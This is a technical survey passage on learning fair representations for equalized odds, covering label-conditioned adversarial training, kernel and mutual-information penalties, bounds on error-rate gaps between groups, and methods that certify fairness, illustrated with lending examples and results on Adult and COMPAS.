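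Zhao and Gordon tested their result on the Adult dataset, in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000. They trained one network without an adversary and others with an adversary that tried to predict sex from the representation. With the strongest adversary, the selection gap fell from 18.9 to 2.8 percentage points, and the sum of the error rates for men and women rose from 27.5% to 36.0%. The theory suggests such a rise, but its lower bound on the sum at that selection gap is only 16.9%. Most of the error must therefore have had other causes, such as the difficulty of predicting income or of training against an adversary.

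### When marginal independence is a reasonable aim

Sometimes demographic parity itself is the goal. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, cite the four-fifths rule from the 1978 US guidelines on employee selection, a rule of thumb under which an employer may be liable for discrimination if it hires from one group at less than four fifths of the rate for another. Bargh and colleagues report that the Dutch human rights institute's assessment framework calls for comparing each group's share of the people a profiling system selects with that group's share of the population. They prove that requiring these shares to match is equivalent to requiring demographic parity. An organisation that must meet such a test, and that passes representations on to other users, has a good reason to want Z independent of A.

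The labels may also be missing. A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it has no labels for the applicants it refused. An encoder can learn marginal independence from X and A alone, whereas class-conditional independence also requires Y. Bargh and colleagues think that lacking reliable labels is arguably the more common situation in practice, though they urge people to check whether base rates differ before relying on parity. Parikh and colleagues advise against marginal independence unless the base rates are nearly equal, but allow that it may help when a model moves to a new setting without labels. Nearly equal base rates make the forced errors small but do not guarantee equalized odds, as the exclusive-or example shows.

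A third possibility is that labels exist but shouldn't be trusted. Hertweck and colleagues examine a well-known argument by Friedler and colleagues, who distinguish people's real abilities from measurements of them. If the groups have the same abilities and look different only because of the measurements, selecting them at equal rates corrects a mistake. But if the measurements are biased and the groups' abilities also differ, imposing equal rates may itself discriminate.

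Hertweck and colleagues add that "equal abilities" can mean two things. Groups may be equally able now, or they may have had the same potential at birth but developed it unequally because, for example, one group had worse schools. In the second case, the measurements could be accurate and the difference still unjust. They argue that knowing where a difference came from does not settle whether to impose parity, and they use two counterexamples to also reject the rule that parity is right exactly when the difference comes from injustice or bad measurement.

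Doubts about the labels affect the classifier as well as the choice of fairness criterion, because the bank needs labels to train it. Barocas and colleagues suggest that if people cannot agree on an adequate target to predict, it may be right to suspend supervised learning for that decision.

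## How are representations made independent within each label?

Training an encoder for accuracy alone does not control what its representation reveals about the group, so developers add a second training goal. The dominant approach, according to Zhao and colleagues, is to train the encoder against an adversary, as Edwards and Storkey did for marginal independence. Developers can adapt this method to equalized odds by making a small change to what the adversary receives.

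### Training against an adversary

The set-up has three networks. The encoder computes Z from X, the task head predicts Y from Z, and the adversary predicts A from Z. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. A batch of examples passes through the encoder, and the task head and the adversary make their predictions.
2. The task head and the adversary each adjust their weights to lower their own prediction loss.
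3. The encoder adjusts its weights to lower the task head's loss and raise the adversary's.

Written as one objective, this is

min over encoder and task head, max over adversary: L(Y from Z) − λ L(A from Z),

where L is a prediction loss, usually cross-entropy, and λ is a trade-off weight. At λ = 0 the adversary has no influence on the encoder. The larger λ is, the more accuracy the encoder gives up to hide the group.

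Standard training software only lowers losses, so developers use gradient reversal to train the encoder to raise the adversary's loss. In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) put a layer between the encoder and the adversary that passes Z forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. The gradient that improves the adversary therefore pushes the encoder in the opposite direction. The developer discards the adversary after training.

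Suppose the adversary is always the best possible predictor of A from Z. Its cross-entropy loss is then H(A | Z), the uncertainty about A that remains once Z is known, and this equals H(A) − I(Z; A). The encoder can't change H(A), so in effect it minimises

L(Y from Z) + λ I(Z; A).

The penalty is zero exactly when Z is independent of A. Ideally, then, standard adversarial training reaches marginal independence, which gives demographic parity but not equalized odds. Training may fall short of this even with an ideal adversary, because with a finite λ the best encoder may keep a little information about A that improves its predictions of Y.

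### Giving the adversary the label

If the adversary receives Y as well as Z, its best possible loss becomes H(A | Z, Y), which equals H(A | Y) − I(Z; A | Y). The encoder can't change H(A | Y) either, so it now minimises

L(Y from Z) + λ I(Z; A | Y),

and this penalty is zero exactly when Z is class-conditionally independent of A. The two goals also conflict less than before. If X determined Y exactly, the representation Z = Y would minimise both terms at once, whatever the base rates. Only the adversary needs Y as an input, and only during training.

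In the example with base rates of 60% and 30%, an adversary given only Y, whether each applicant would repay, can already predict the group correctly for 65% of applicants. The encoder only has to make Z useless to an adversary that already has Y, and doesn't have to push its accuracy below 65%. An adversary without Y would penalise the encoder for revealing who repays, because repayment itself helps predict the group.

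A developer can get the same effect by training a separate adversary for each label, using only the examples with that label. An adversary trained on the examples with only one label promotes independence from the sensitive attribute only within that label.

Beutel and colleagues used this last option to show that the adversary's training data determine which fairness notion results. They predicted whether people in the Adult dataset earned more than $50,000, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and averaged ten training runs for each setting. Without an adversary, the network was 82.3% accurate, and its accuracy differed between men and women by 10.8 percentage points among low earners and 5.9 among high earners. In each income group, the gap narrowed most when the adversary was trained only on that group. Training the adversary on equal numbers of high and low earners improved every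 measure.

In most settings, training the adversary on just 500 examples with a known gender, or 1.5% of the training data, had a significant effect. Balance mattered more than the amount of data. With equal numbers of men and women, the adversary improved fairness much more and the results varied less between runs, though accuracy fell further. Within a single label, balancing the groups changes only how well the adversary learns, not the ideal end point, because whether two distributions match doesn't depend on how many people are in each group.

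Zhao and colleagues built this balance into the objective. They trained one adversary per label and measured each by its balanced error, the sum of its error rates on the two groups:

min over encoder and task head, max over adversaries: BER(Y from Z) − λ [BER₀(A from Z) + BER₁(A from Z)].

BER₀ is the adversary's balanced error on people with Y = 0, and BER₁ is its balanced error on people with Y = 1. Guessing the same group for everyone gives a balanced error of 1, however unequal the group sizes are. The best adversary's balanced error is 1 minus the total variation distance between the groups, so it also limits how unfair a classifier can be. Error counts are hard to optimise directly, so in practice the method uses cross-entropy and weights rarer classes more heavily.

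The task head also uses balanced error, but for a different reason. Equalized odds allows overall error rates to differ between groups, and Zhao and colleagues wanted those rates to be close too. They proved that when equalized odds holds, a small balanced error on Y keeps both groups' error rates small and close together.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on Adult and on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in which the label is reoffending within two years and the base rates are 40.0% for white and 52.9% for black defendants. On Adult, the full method, a variant of it with an ordinary task loss, and the earlier method of Madras and colleagues all reached a small equalized-odds gap. The variant reduced the gap more than the earlier method did, which they attribute to the variant's two adversaries and cross-entropy loss. Only the full method also narrowed the gap between the groups'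 overall error rates, from about 12 points to almost none at the largest λ. But this raised the total error considerably, because only 24.6% of people in Adult have the positive label and balanced error gives the error rate on them the same weight as the error rate on everyone else. On COMPAS, where the labels are nearly balanced, the full method had the best trade-off of those tested.

### Does conditioning help in practice?

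Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022), in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, compared several ways of giving the adversary the label. They tested these on classifying tweets as happy or sad, with the author's race inferred from dialect, and on identifying which of 28 occupations a biography described, with four groups defined by gender and economic status. Their own design passes Z through one transformation shared by all labels and another specific to the person's label, then gives the adversary the sum of the two outputs.

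The model reported for each method is the fairest one that lost at most 5% of accuracy on development data. The fairness score is 100 minus a typical gap in true positive rates across all labels. The table gives test results in percent, with standard deviations over five runs.

| Adversary | Tweets: fairness | Tweets: accuracy | Biographies: fairness | Biographies: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
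| None | 61.2 ± 1.4 | 72.3 ± 0.5 | 55.5 ± 3.0 | 81.5 ± 0.2 |
| Without the label | 92.9 ± 4.1 | 68.1 ± 10.1 | 62.0 ± 2.2 | 77.2 ± 3.0 |
| Without the label, enlarged | 92.0 ± 3.1 | 72.5 ± 2.3 | 62.1 ± 1.3 | 77.9 ± 2.9 |
| Label as an extra input | 93.7 ± 3.9 | 67.9 ± 10.1 | 59.9 ± 2.7 | 77.6 ± 1.1 |
| One adversary per label | 95.3 ± 3.3 | 68.3 ± 10.3 | 65.5 ± 4.6 | 77.6 ± 3.3 |
| Shared and label-specific parts | 95.2 ± 1.2 | 70.3 ± 0.5 | 63.7 ± 2.6 | 77.6 ± 2.4 |

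Their design scored 2.3 points higher than the standard adversary on tweets and 1.7 points higher on biographies. The enlarged adversary had more parameters than theirs and still did worse, so size alone doesn't explain the gain. But the difference on tweets is smaller than the standard adversary's spread there, and the difference on biographies is smaller than either method's spread there. Most of the improvement on tweets came from using any adversary at all.

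Adding the label as an input to the adversary helped least. One likely reason is that the added label can only shift a linear adversary's cutoff, so a high Z has to point to the same group for repayers and defaulters. In the exclusive-or example, a high Z points to group 1 among defaulters but to group 0 among repayers, which no linear rule can represent. A neural network can represent this, but it has to learn the interaction during training.

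The fairness score also doesn't fully measure equalized odds on biographies. Han and colleagues treat equal true positive rates for every label as equivalent to equalized odds, which is correct for two labels but not for the 28 in the biographies. If the model recognises male and female surgeons equally often but mistakes only the women for nurses, the true positive rates match but equalized odds fails.

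The training target had a larger effect in the results that Song and colleagues list for Madras and colleagues' method on the Adult dataset. With an adversarial objective for demographic parity, the equalized-odds gap was 0.244 and the demographic-parity gap was 0.029. Switching the objective to equalized odds reduced the equalized-odds gap to 0.074 but raised the demographic-parity gap to 0.125.

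Label-conditioned adversaries remain in use. *When Popularity Fails* (2026) describes a recommender system with one adversary for users and another for items. Both receive the label (whether the user interacted with the item) and train the encoder through gradient reversal.

### Penalising the dependence directly

A developer can also add a measure of dependence to the training loss. Song and colleagues use conditional mutual information, which for a yes/no label is

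I(Z; A | Y) = P(Y = 1) I(Z; A | Y = 1) + P(Y = 0) I(Z; A | Y = 0).

The dependence between Z and A given Y is hard to compute. Song and colleagues estimate it with a classifier that predicts A from Z and Y, which is effectively an adversary. If that classifier is weaker than the best possible one, the estimate is too low.

Their method lets the developer control the trade-off by setting a limit on the information instead of choosing λ. λ then rises automatically while the estimated information exceeds the limit. On the Adult dataset, a single run kept three information measures, including the one for equalized odds, below a limit of 0.1. Finding suitable weights by hand took twelve times as much computation.

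Kernel penalties need no adversary. A kernel k(z, z′) is a measure of similarity between two representations that is, for example, close to 1 when they nearly coincide and close to 0 when they are far apart. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares average similarities within and between groups:

MMD² = E[k(Z₀, Z₀′)] + E[k(Z₁, Z₁′)] − 2 E[k(Z₀, Z₁)],

where Z₀ and Z₀′ are the representations of two random members of group 0, and Z₁ and Z₁′ those of two random members of group 1. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Computing it separately for repayers and defaulters and adding the results gives a penalty that is zero exactly under class-conditional independence.

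Ni and Huo (2025), in *Kernel-based Equalized Odds*, explain why one would use MMD when total variation distance matches the fairness definition more directly. When the groups' representations don't overlap, total variation distance stays at its maximum under small changes to the encoder, so it gives training no direction to follow. But they don't add up the two labels' discrepancies. Writing m(a, y) for the average kernel features of people in group a with label y, their criterion is

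EO_k = ‖(1 − π₀)[m(0, 0) − m(1, 0)] + π₀[m(0, 1) − m(1, 1)]‖.

It reweights group 1 to have group 0's base rate, π₀, and then compares the groups as wholes. Class-conditional independence makes EO_k zero, but the converse fails, because a difference among repayers can cancel one among defaulters. Suppose π₀ is 60%, and Z equals 1 for 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in group 0, but for 60% of repayers and 50% of defaulters in group 1. After reweighting, Z equals 1 for 56% of each group:

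0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 50% = 56%.

So EO_k is zero, yet a bank that sets Ŷ = Z has true positive rates of 80% and 60% and false positive rates of 20% and 50% in the two groups. Ni and Huo say that when the groups have equal base rates, minimising EO_k enforces both demographic parity and equalized odds. The exclusive-or example is a counterexample to the claim about equalized odds. Their paper is purely theoretical, and its main practical result is that the error in estimating EO_k² from n examples shrinks roughly as 1/√n, uniformly over a large class of neural encoders. This bounds the error in measuring the criterion but doesn't show that the criterion suffices for equalized odds. The sum of separate discrepancies for each label is the safer penalty.

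Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, designed a kernel penalty that also works when Y and A are continuous, such as income and age. Before training the encoder, they estimate what Y alone predicts about A and subtract it. Among the 600 repayers in group 0 and 300 in group 1, for example, the chance of belonging to group 1 is one third, so the remainder is −1/3 for a repayer in group 0 and 2/3 for one in group 1. The penalty then measures whether anything in Z still varies with the remainder:

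CIRCE = ‖E[φ(Z) ⊗ (ψ(A, Y) − E[ψ(A, Y) | Y])]‖².

Here φ and ψ are the features that the kernels define, and ⊗ multiplies every feature in one list by every feature in the other. With rich enough kernels, CIRCE is zero if and only if Z is independent of A given Y. ψ depends on Y as well as A, which prevents the cancellation that affects EO_k.

Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025), in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*, instead match every group's representation to a standard normal distribution. They compare characteristic functions, φ_a(t) = E[exp(i t·Z) | A = a], which determine a distribution completely:

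penalty = Σ_a E_T |φ_a(T) − exp(−‖T‖²/2)|²,

where T is a random test point. With test points drawn from, say, a normal distribution, a penalty of zero means that all groups have the same distribution of Z, so it gives marginal independence. A version for equalized odds would need a different target distribution for each label. If repayers and defaulters shared one target, Z would carry no information about repayment.

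Hwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Enforcing Conditional Independence for Fair Representation Learning and Causal Image Generation*, test for independence by shuffling. Within each training batch, they replace each person's representation with one drawn at random from people who share the label. One discriminator tries to tell real pairs (Z, Y) from shuffled ones, and another does the same with A included. If L₁ and L₂ are the two discriminators' losses, the penalty is

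L_CI = (L₁ − L₂)².

With ideal discriminators, the quantity is zero when knowing A makes the shuffling no easier to detect, which means that Z is independent of A given Y. In an experiment on predicting sex from 1,270 face photographs, with skin type as the sensitive attribute, the average gap in true positive rates was 5.0 ± 2.5 points with a constraint on the representation, 9.9 ± 6.0 with a constraint on only the final prediction, and 11.5 ± 1.1 with no constraint.

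### Practical obstacles

Every method here needs A for at least some of the training data, which is a problem for lenders that aren't allowed to ask for it. Beutel and colleagues' results with 500 such examples suggest that a small sample can help, but 500 are too few to establish that independence holds. Han and colleagues had both gender and economic status for only 28% of the biographies in their study. They trained the task head on all the biographies and the adversary on that 28%, and got a somewhat worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

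Training the encoder also requires Y, the label for the downstream task. Luo and colleagues, for example, extend their method from demographic parity to equalized odds by imposing its limit separately among people with Y = 1 and among people with Y = 0.

Conditioning on the label also divides the data into smaller cells, because equalized odds splits a sample by group and label, while demographic parity splits it only by group (*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, 2025). In the version of Adult that Zhao and colleagues used, women with high incomes make up about 3.7% of the data, or roughly 1,100 of the 30,162 training examples. A random batch of 32 contains about one of them, far too few to estimate a distribution. Pogodin and colleagues avoid part of this problem by estimating the relationship between A and Y only once, on separate data, which leaves less to estimate from each batch.

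Having many labels makes the cells even smaller. With 28 occupations and four groups, the biographies fall into 112 cells. Of the 72,578 annotated training biographies, 221 describe rappers, and only about two of those describe women in the less wealthy group. No adversary can learn from two people what distinguishes them from other rappers. Conditional mutual information also weights each label by its frequency, so rappers get only 0.3% of the weight in the penalty. An encoder could therefore reveal their group while barely increasing the penalty, even though equalized odds requires equal treatment of rappers. More labels also require a larger adversary. The one Han and colleagues designed has parts specific to each label, and it grew from about 540,000 parameters for two labels to 5.1 million for 28.

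Adversarial training can also be unstable. Suppose the adversary has learned to predict group 0 when Z is high. The encoder can raise the adversary's loss by giving high values to group 1 instead, which makes the adversary's predictions confidently wrong but leaves the group just as predictable from Z. The adversary then learns the new rule, the encoder reverses it again, and this cycle can repeat indefinitely. If training stops just after a reversal, the adversary's loss is high even though a newly trained adversary would quickly learn to predict the group.

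The experiments show signs of such trouble. On tweets, the accuracy of the standard adversarial method varied by 10 points between runs. On Adult, *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports an equalized-odds gap of 14.2 ± 8.6 points for an adversarial method and 2.35 ± 1.15 for the paper's own distribution-matching penalty. Researchers may tune their own method more carefully than a rival, but the adversarial method's large spread fits the other evidence. Hwa and colleagues also saw some instability with their penalty when they gave it a large weight.

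Parikh and colleagues conclude from their experiments that most well-known methods fail to remove demographic information accurately. For their main comparisons they chose normalizing flows, which are reversible encoders that allow direct calculation of the distribution of Z. Sinigaglia and colleagues point out that the original version of this method trains a separate encoder for each group, so it needs to know a person's group to encode them. A bank using it would have to ask each applicant for their group, which fair representations were supposed to make unnecessary.

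## How much unfairness can approximate independence leave?

No training method makes Z exactly independent of A within each label, and an adversarial run that stops at a bad moment can leave a lot of dependence. In theory, total variation distance gives the exact size of the largest gap in error rates a bank could then produce, but it is difficult to estimate from data.

### The largest gap any classifier can have

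The inequality behind the equalized-odds proof also limits the gap when the distance isn't zero. Let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of Z among repayers in the two groups. A classifier that approves everyone whose Z falls in a set E has true positive rates P₀(E) and P₁(E), so

|TPR₀ − TPR₁| ≤ TV(P₀, P₁).

The same inequality holds for false positive rates among defaulters. A bank can't exceed the limit by randomising its decisions, because a randomised classifier is an average of deterministic ones.

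A classifier always reaches the limit if it approves exactly the applicants whose Z is more common among group 1's repayers than among group 0's. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) proves that the same comparison is also the best possible rule for guessing the group. In the earlier example with low, middle and high bands, suppose everyone is a repayer. The low and middle bands are more common in group 1. A bank that approves exactly those two bands approves 50% of group 0 and 70% of group 1, and the 20-point gap equals the distance of 0.20.

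Zhao and colleagues define the equalized-odds gap as the larger of two differences between groups, the difference in true positive rates and the difference in false positive rates. The maximum gap over all classifiers is therefore the larger of the two within-label distances. If a bank only wants accurate predictions, its classifier's gap may be far below this maximum, and a classifier that approves everybody has no gap.

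### Reading the limit from an adversary's score

An adversary that guesses "group 1" whenever Z falls in E is right for a share P₁(E) of group 1 and a share 1 − P₀(E) of group 0. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

½ [P₁(E) + 1 − P₀(E)] = ½ + ½ [P₁(E) − P₀(E)].

The best choice of E makes the last bracket equal to the total variation distance. If b is the best possible balanced accuracy among people with a given label, then

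largest gap = 2b − 1.

A best balanced accuracy of 55% therefore allows a gap of 10 points, and 75% allows 50 points.

An adversary's ordinary accuracy can be badly misleading here. Suppose there are 950 repayers in group 0 and 50 in group 1, and Z equals 1 for all 50 and for 60 of the 950. Even among people with Z = 1, group 0 is the better guess, so no adversary can beat the 95% accuracy of always guessing group 0. Yet a bank that approves only people with Z = 1 approves 100% of group 1's repayers and 6% of group 0's. Balanced accuracy reveals the problem, since the best adversary reaches 97%.

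Madras and colleagues report that a separate network predicted patients' age group from one of the learned representations with 76.1% accuracy, when always guessing the larger group would give about 74%. With groups of those sizes, always guessing the larger one can be the most accurate rule even when the distance between the groups is 0.65, so accuracy near 74% doesn't show that the distance is small.

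Many audits report AUROC instead, the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate for an adversary that outputs a score. It is the probability that a random member of group 1 scores higher than a random member of group 0, with ties counted as half. The best possible adversary's curve never bends inwards, and at one point its height exceeds its horizontal position by exactly the total variation distance. The area is therefore at least (1 + TV)/2, which gives

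largest gap ≤ 2 × AUROC − 1.

This version is looser. If the best possible AUROC within a label is 0.60, the largest gap lies somewhere between 11 and 20 points.

### From mutual information to a gap

Some methods limit mutual information instead of an adversary's accuracy. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021) proves that a limit on I(Z; A) also limits the demographic-parity gap of every classifier built on Z. The paper notes that this doesn't follow just from the fact that processing Z can't add information about A, because that fact doesn't involve selection rates. It leaves equalized odds for future work, but a similar argument works within each label.

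Let I be the mutual information between Z and A among people with a given label, measured in nats (natural-log units). Let p be group 1's share of those people, and M = (1 − p)P₀ + pP₁ the distribution of Z among all of them.

1. By definition, I = (1 − p) KL(P₀‖M) + p KL(P₁‖M). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of the probabilities that two distributions give to the same value.
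2. P₀ differs from M only because a share p of M comes from group 1, so TV(P₀, M) = p × TV(P₀, P₁). Likewise, TV(P₁, M) = (1 − p) × TV(P₀, P₁).
3. Pinsker's inequality states that KL(P‖Q) ≥ 2 TV(P, Q)². Applying it to both terms gives I ≥ 2p(1 − p) TV(P₀, P₁)².

Rearranging gives

largest gap ≤ √( I / (2p(1 − p)) ).

With equally large groups, 0.01 nats allows a gap of 14 points. If group 1 makes up only 5% of the people with that label, the same 0.01 nats allows 32 points, because a small group contributes little to the average. A bank can come close to this bound by approving 50% of 950 repayers in group 0 and 81% of 50 repayers in group 1, a gap of 31 points, with decisions that carry just under 0.01 nats about the group.

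Limits that look strict can therefore allow large gaps between groups. Song and colleagues kept their information measures on the Adult dataset below 0.1. Within one label, 0.1 nats of information allows a 45-point gap even when the groups are equally large. I(Z; A | Y) is an average over labels, so a label that covers a tenth of the population could have ten times the average.

### The bound for an adversary that receives the label

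Madras and colleagues prove a version of the limit for an adversary that receives both Z and Y. They measure the equalized-odds gap as the sum of the two differences, not the larger one. The adversary's score is the sum of its accuracies on the four combinations of group and label, minus 2, so a constant guess scores 0 and a perfect adversary scores 2. They show that the best adversary's score is at least as large as the equalized-odds gap of every classifier built on Z.

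As with demographic parity, the proof turns any unfair classifier into an adversary. Suppose a bank approves 80% of repayers in group 0 and 60% in group 1, and 20% of defaulters in group 0 and 50% in group 1. The gap is 20 + 30 = 50 points. An adversary can copy the bank's decisions as follows:

- Among repayers, it guesses group 0 for everyone the bank approves and group 1 for everyone else. It is right for 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1.
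- Among defaulters, it does the opposite, and is right for 80% of group 0 and 50% of group 1.

The four accuracies sum to 2.5, so the adversary scores 0.5, exactly the bank's gap. The best adversary does at least as well.

The limit on the sum isn't always reachable, because the adversary can use a different rule for each label and the bank, which doesn't know Y, cannot. Suppose Z takes four values with these frequencies:

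| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers, group 0 | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Repayers, group 1 | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Defaulters, group 0 | 30% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Defaulters, group 1 | 20% | 30% | 20% | 30% |

The best adversary scores 0.40 by separating values 1 and 2 from 3 and 4 among repayers, and values 1 and 3 from 2 and 4 among defaulters. A bank has to choose one set of values for everyone, and none of the 16 possible sets gives differences that sum to more than 0.20. The theorem's bound still holds, but here it is twice the largest sum that any of these sets gives.

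Madras and colleagues add that an adversary given only the prediction Ŷ and the label would penalise only the unfairness of the classifier that produced Ŷ. The adversary needs direct access to the representation Z to limit how unfair other classifiers can be.

### Why a failed attack proves little

All of these limits refer to the best possible adversary. A real adversary or probe may do worse, so its accuracy gives only a lower bound on the largest gap. If it reaches a balanced accuracy of 55%, some classifier has a gap of at least 10 points, but the largest gap could be 90 points.

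For marginal independence, Song and colleagues quantify how much an adversary can underestimate the mutual information between Z and A. An adversary that outputs probabilities gives an estimate of this quantity, and the true value is at most that estimate plus ℓ, where ℓ measures how far the adversary's probabilities are from the correct ones. Finding ℓ requires knowing the best adversary. If an adversary ignores Z, its estimate is zero and ℓ equals the full mutual information.

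Song and colleagues also use the information that Z carries about the person's data and group together as an upper limit on leakage about the group, which needs no adversary. This limit is valid but very loose. On Adult it was about 10 nats, although Z can carry at most 0.69 nats about A when there are only two groups.

Elazar and Goldberg demonstrated the problem early, in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). Their adversary's accuracy fell to chance during training, but a new classifier trained on the finished representations still predicted the writers' demographic attributes well above chance.

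Balunović and colleagues repeated this kind of attack against three adversarial methods on the Adult dataset. They first used adversaries of the type used in training, then stronger ones or ones that preprocessed Z. All figures are percentages, and the last row shows their own method.

| Method | Accuracy on income | Adversary of the training type | Other adversary | Proven maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
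| Adversarial Forgetting | 86.0 | 66.7 | 74.5 | none |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.9 | 50.0 | 85.2 | none |
| Madras and colleagues, demographic-parity version | 86.1 | 72.1 | 84.6 | none |
| Fair Normalizing Flows | 84.4 | not applicable | 59.6 | 61.1 |

MaxEnt-ARL trains the encoder to make the adversary as uncertain as possible, and by that measure it had succeeded completely. The figure rose from 50.0% to 85.2% after a simple preprocessing step proposed by Gupta and colleagues, which rescales each coordinate of Z to a standard mean and spread. A model no more complex than the original adversary could then easily predict the attribute. Rescaling is reversible, so it can't add information or change the total variation distance. Z already contained the information, in a form that the first adversary failed to learn. Rescaling is also a routine step before training a classifier, so a bank could expose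 the information without meaning to. Some of the representations Gupta and colleagues tested led to larger demographic-parity gaps than a network trained with no fairness constraint.

These failures can occur even when a good representation exists. Balunović and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which flipping the signs of one group's inputs hides the group perfectly and still allows nearly perfect prediction of the label. They ran adversarial training on this dataset 100 times with different random seeds, and few of the runs found a representation that hid the group.

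### A large search for leakage

In *10 Years of Fair Representations* (2024), Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues replaced the usual few probes with automated machine learning, which searches over preprocessing steps, model types and settings. They tested eight methods on six datasets, which took about 225,000 model fits and another 110,000 fits by the automated search.

The eight methods led to roughly equally fair decisions, but their representations differed sharply. When the weight on fairness was high, the search did little better than chance against methods that add randomness to Z or round it to a few values. Against four deterministic methods that do not round Z, including a standard adversarial one, it stayed well above chance at many or all settings. On COMPAS, the adversarial method produced fair decisions from representations that still revealed the group. Cerrato and colleagues suggest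 that a classifier can look fair because it is weak.

They measured leakage without conditioning on the label, however, so a probe that beats chance may only be detecting a difference in base rates between groups. Even this search gives only a lower bound on leakage.

### What deterministic encoders keep

Cerrato and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the pattern. If an encoder maps every distinct input to a distinct representation, someone could in principle reverse it, so Z contains exactly as much information about A as X does. Their theorem applies this to deterministic networks whose activation functions, such as tanh and the sigmoid, never map two numbers to the same value. The same argument holds among inputs that share a label.

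The theorem as stated is too strong, because a network's weights can also discard information. In the fine-tuning example, Z = S + 0.1 × G combines a useful signal S with a postcode code G. An encoder that gives G a weight of exactly zero instead of 0.1 removes the postcode, whatever the activation function. A weaker version of the theorem still holds for typical weights, because training rarely produces an exact zero and even a tiny nonzero weight keeps all the information.

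Cerrato and colleagues list several exceptions. The popular ReLU activation maps all negative numbers to zero, so the theorem doesn't cover it, although a ReLU version of the adversarial method also failed to remove the information consistently. Rounding merges nearby values, and one deterministic method that rounds did well in the search. Adding randomness also works. If S is independent of A given Y, and the encoder adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to S + 0.1 × G, the largest gap falls from 100 points to at most 4.

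The noise also makes Z less informative about S. A cutoff on Z could previously separate people with S = 1 from people with S = 0 perfectly, but the best cutoff now accepts 69% of those with S = 1 and 31% of those with S = 0. The protection also depends on the bank getting only one representation per applicant. If it can request and average 100 representations of the same person, most of the noise cancels and a gap of about 38 points becomes possible again.

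### What a finite sample can show

For one fixed classifier or adversary, the sampling error is easy to calculate. Balunović and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions. To be 95% sure that a measured gap understates the true gap by at most 5 points, an auditor needs about 3,500 people from each group. For equalized odds, the auditor needs about 3,500 repayers and 3,500 defaulters from each group. With the roughly 1,100 high-earning women in Adult's training data, the margin is 9 points.

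The calculation works only if the auditor chooses the adversary before looking at the test data. Developers often estimate their limits on their training data, and Luo et al. found that such estimates can be too low. When they tuned the methods of Madras et al., Song et al., Gupta et al. and Zhao et al. to respect a chosen limit on validation data, the resulting representations still often exceeded it on new test data.

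Bounding the gap for every possible classifier is much harder, and if Z is continuous, no finite sample can do it without further assumptions. For example, group membership might depend on whether the twentieth decimal digit of Z is odd or even. A classifier that uses that digit could then have a 100-point gap, but the two groups' distributions would look identical to an auditor who didn't check it.

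If Z takes only k values, there are at most 2ᵏ deterministic classifiers, so an auditor can bound the unfairness of all of them at once. With 3,500 people per group and 95% confidence, a standard bound adds a margin of about 7 percentage points to the measured distance when Z has 8 values, and about 20 points when it has 100. This is why some methods with provable guarantees restrict Z to a small set of values, and why those guarantees weaken as the set grows.

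Continuous labels raise a separate problem. If Y is income to the cent, hardly any two people share a label, so there is almost nobody to compare at a given income. Shah and Peters proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that, for continuous variables, no test of conditional independence works in general. If a test wrongly rejects independence at most 5% of the time for every distribution that satisfies it, the test also detects any given violation at most 5% of the time, which is no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

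A variation on the decimal example shows why. Suppose a distant decimal place of Y determines both A and Z. Then Z is independent of A given Y, because Y already fixes both. But in any realistic sample, the data look exactly as they would if Z revealed A, which would violate that conditional independence. An auditor can tell the two cases apart only with an extra assumption, such as that people with similar incomes have similar distributions of Z and A. Yes/no labels avoid this problem because many people share each label.

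### Methods that come with a certificate

Three methods try to give a limit that holds against every classifier.

| Method | What the main certificate covers | What it assumes | How tight it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Normalizing Flows (2021) | Demographic parity | Accurate estimates of each group's input distribution | Within 2 points of the strongest attack's accuracy on Adult |
| FARE (2022) | Demographic parity | A random sample, and a Z with finitely many values | Often several times the target in tests by Luo and colleagues |
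| Luo and colleagues (2025) | Demographic parity, with an extension to equalized odds | A random sample large enough for a t-test, and the best possible adversary | Limits of 4 to 16 points on Adult |

Balunović and colleagues use a separate normalizing flow, or reversible encoder, for each group. Given the probability density of the inputs in group a, the density of the representations follows from a change of variables:

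log p(z | a) = log pₐ(x) + log |det ∂x/∂z|, where x = fₐ⁻¹(z).

The best adversary picks the group with the higher density, so its accuracy can be estimated without training anything. The encoders can hide the group even though they are reversible, because two different reversible maps can send two different groups to the same distribution, as in the sign-flipping example.

On Adult, the certificate limits any adversary to 61.1% accuracy, or a demographic-parity gap of at most 22 points, and the strongest attack reached 59.6%. The certificate is therefore tight, but it still allows a large gap. It also holds only for the estimated input densities. If each estimate is within ε/2 of the true density, the true limit is at most ε higher, but Balunović and colleagues concede that ε is often impractical to compute. They checked the certificate by training adversaries on real data, but the failure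 of those adversaries to exceed the limit is only weak evidence that it holds.

Balunović and colleagues measure the distance between whole groups, which does not limit the equalized-odds gap, although they say it does. A distance measured within each label would limit it. In the exclusive-or example, where Z is 1 when A and Y differ, the whole-group distance is zero but the equalized-odds gap is 100 points. Certifying equalized odds would require a density estimate for every combination of group and label.

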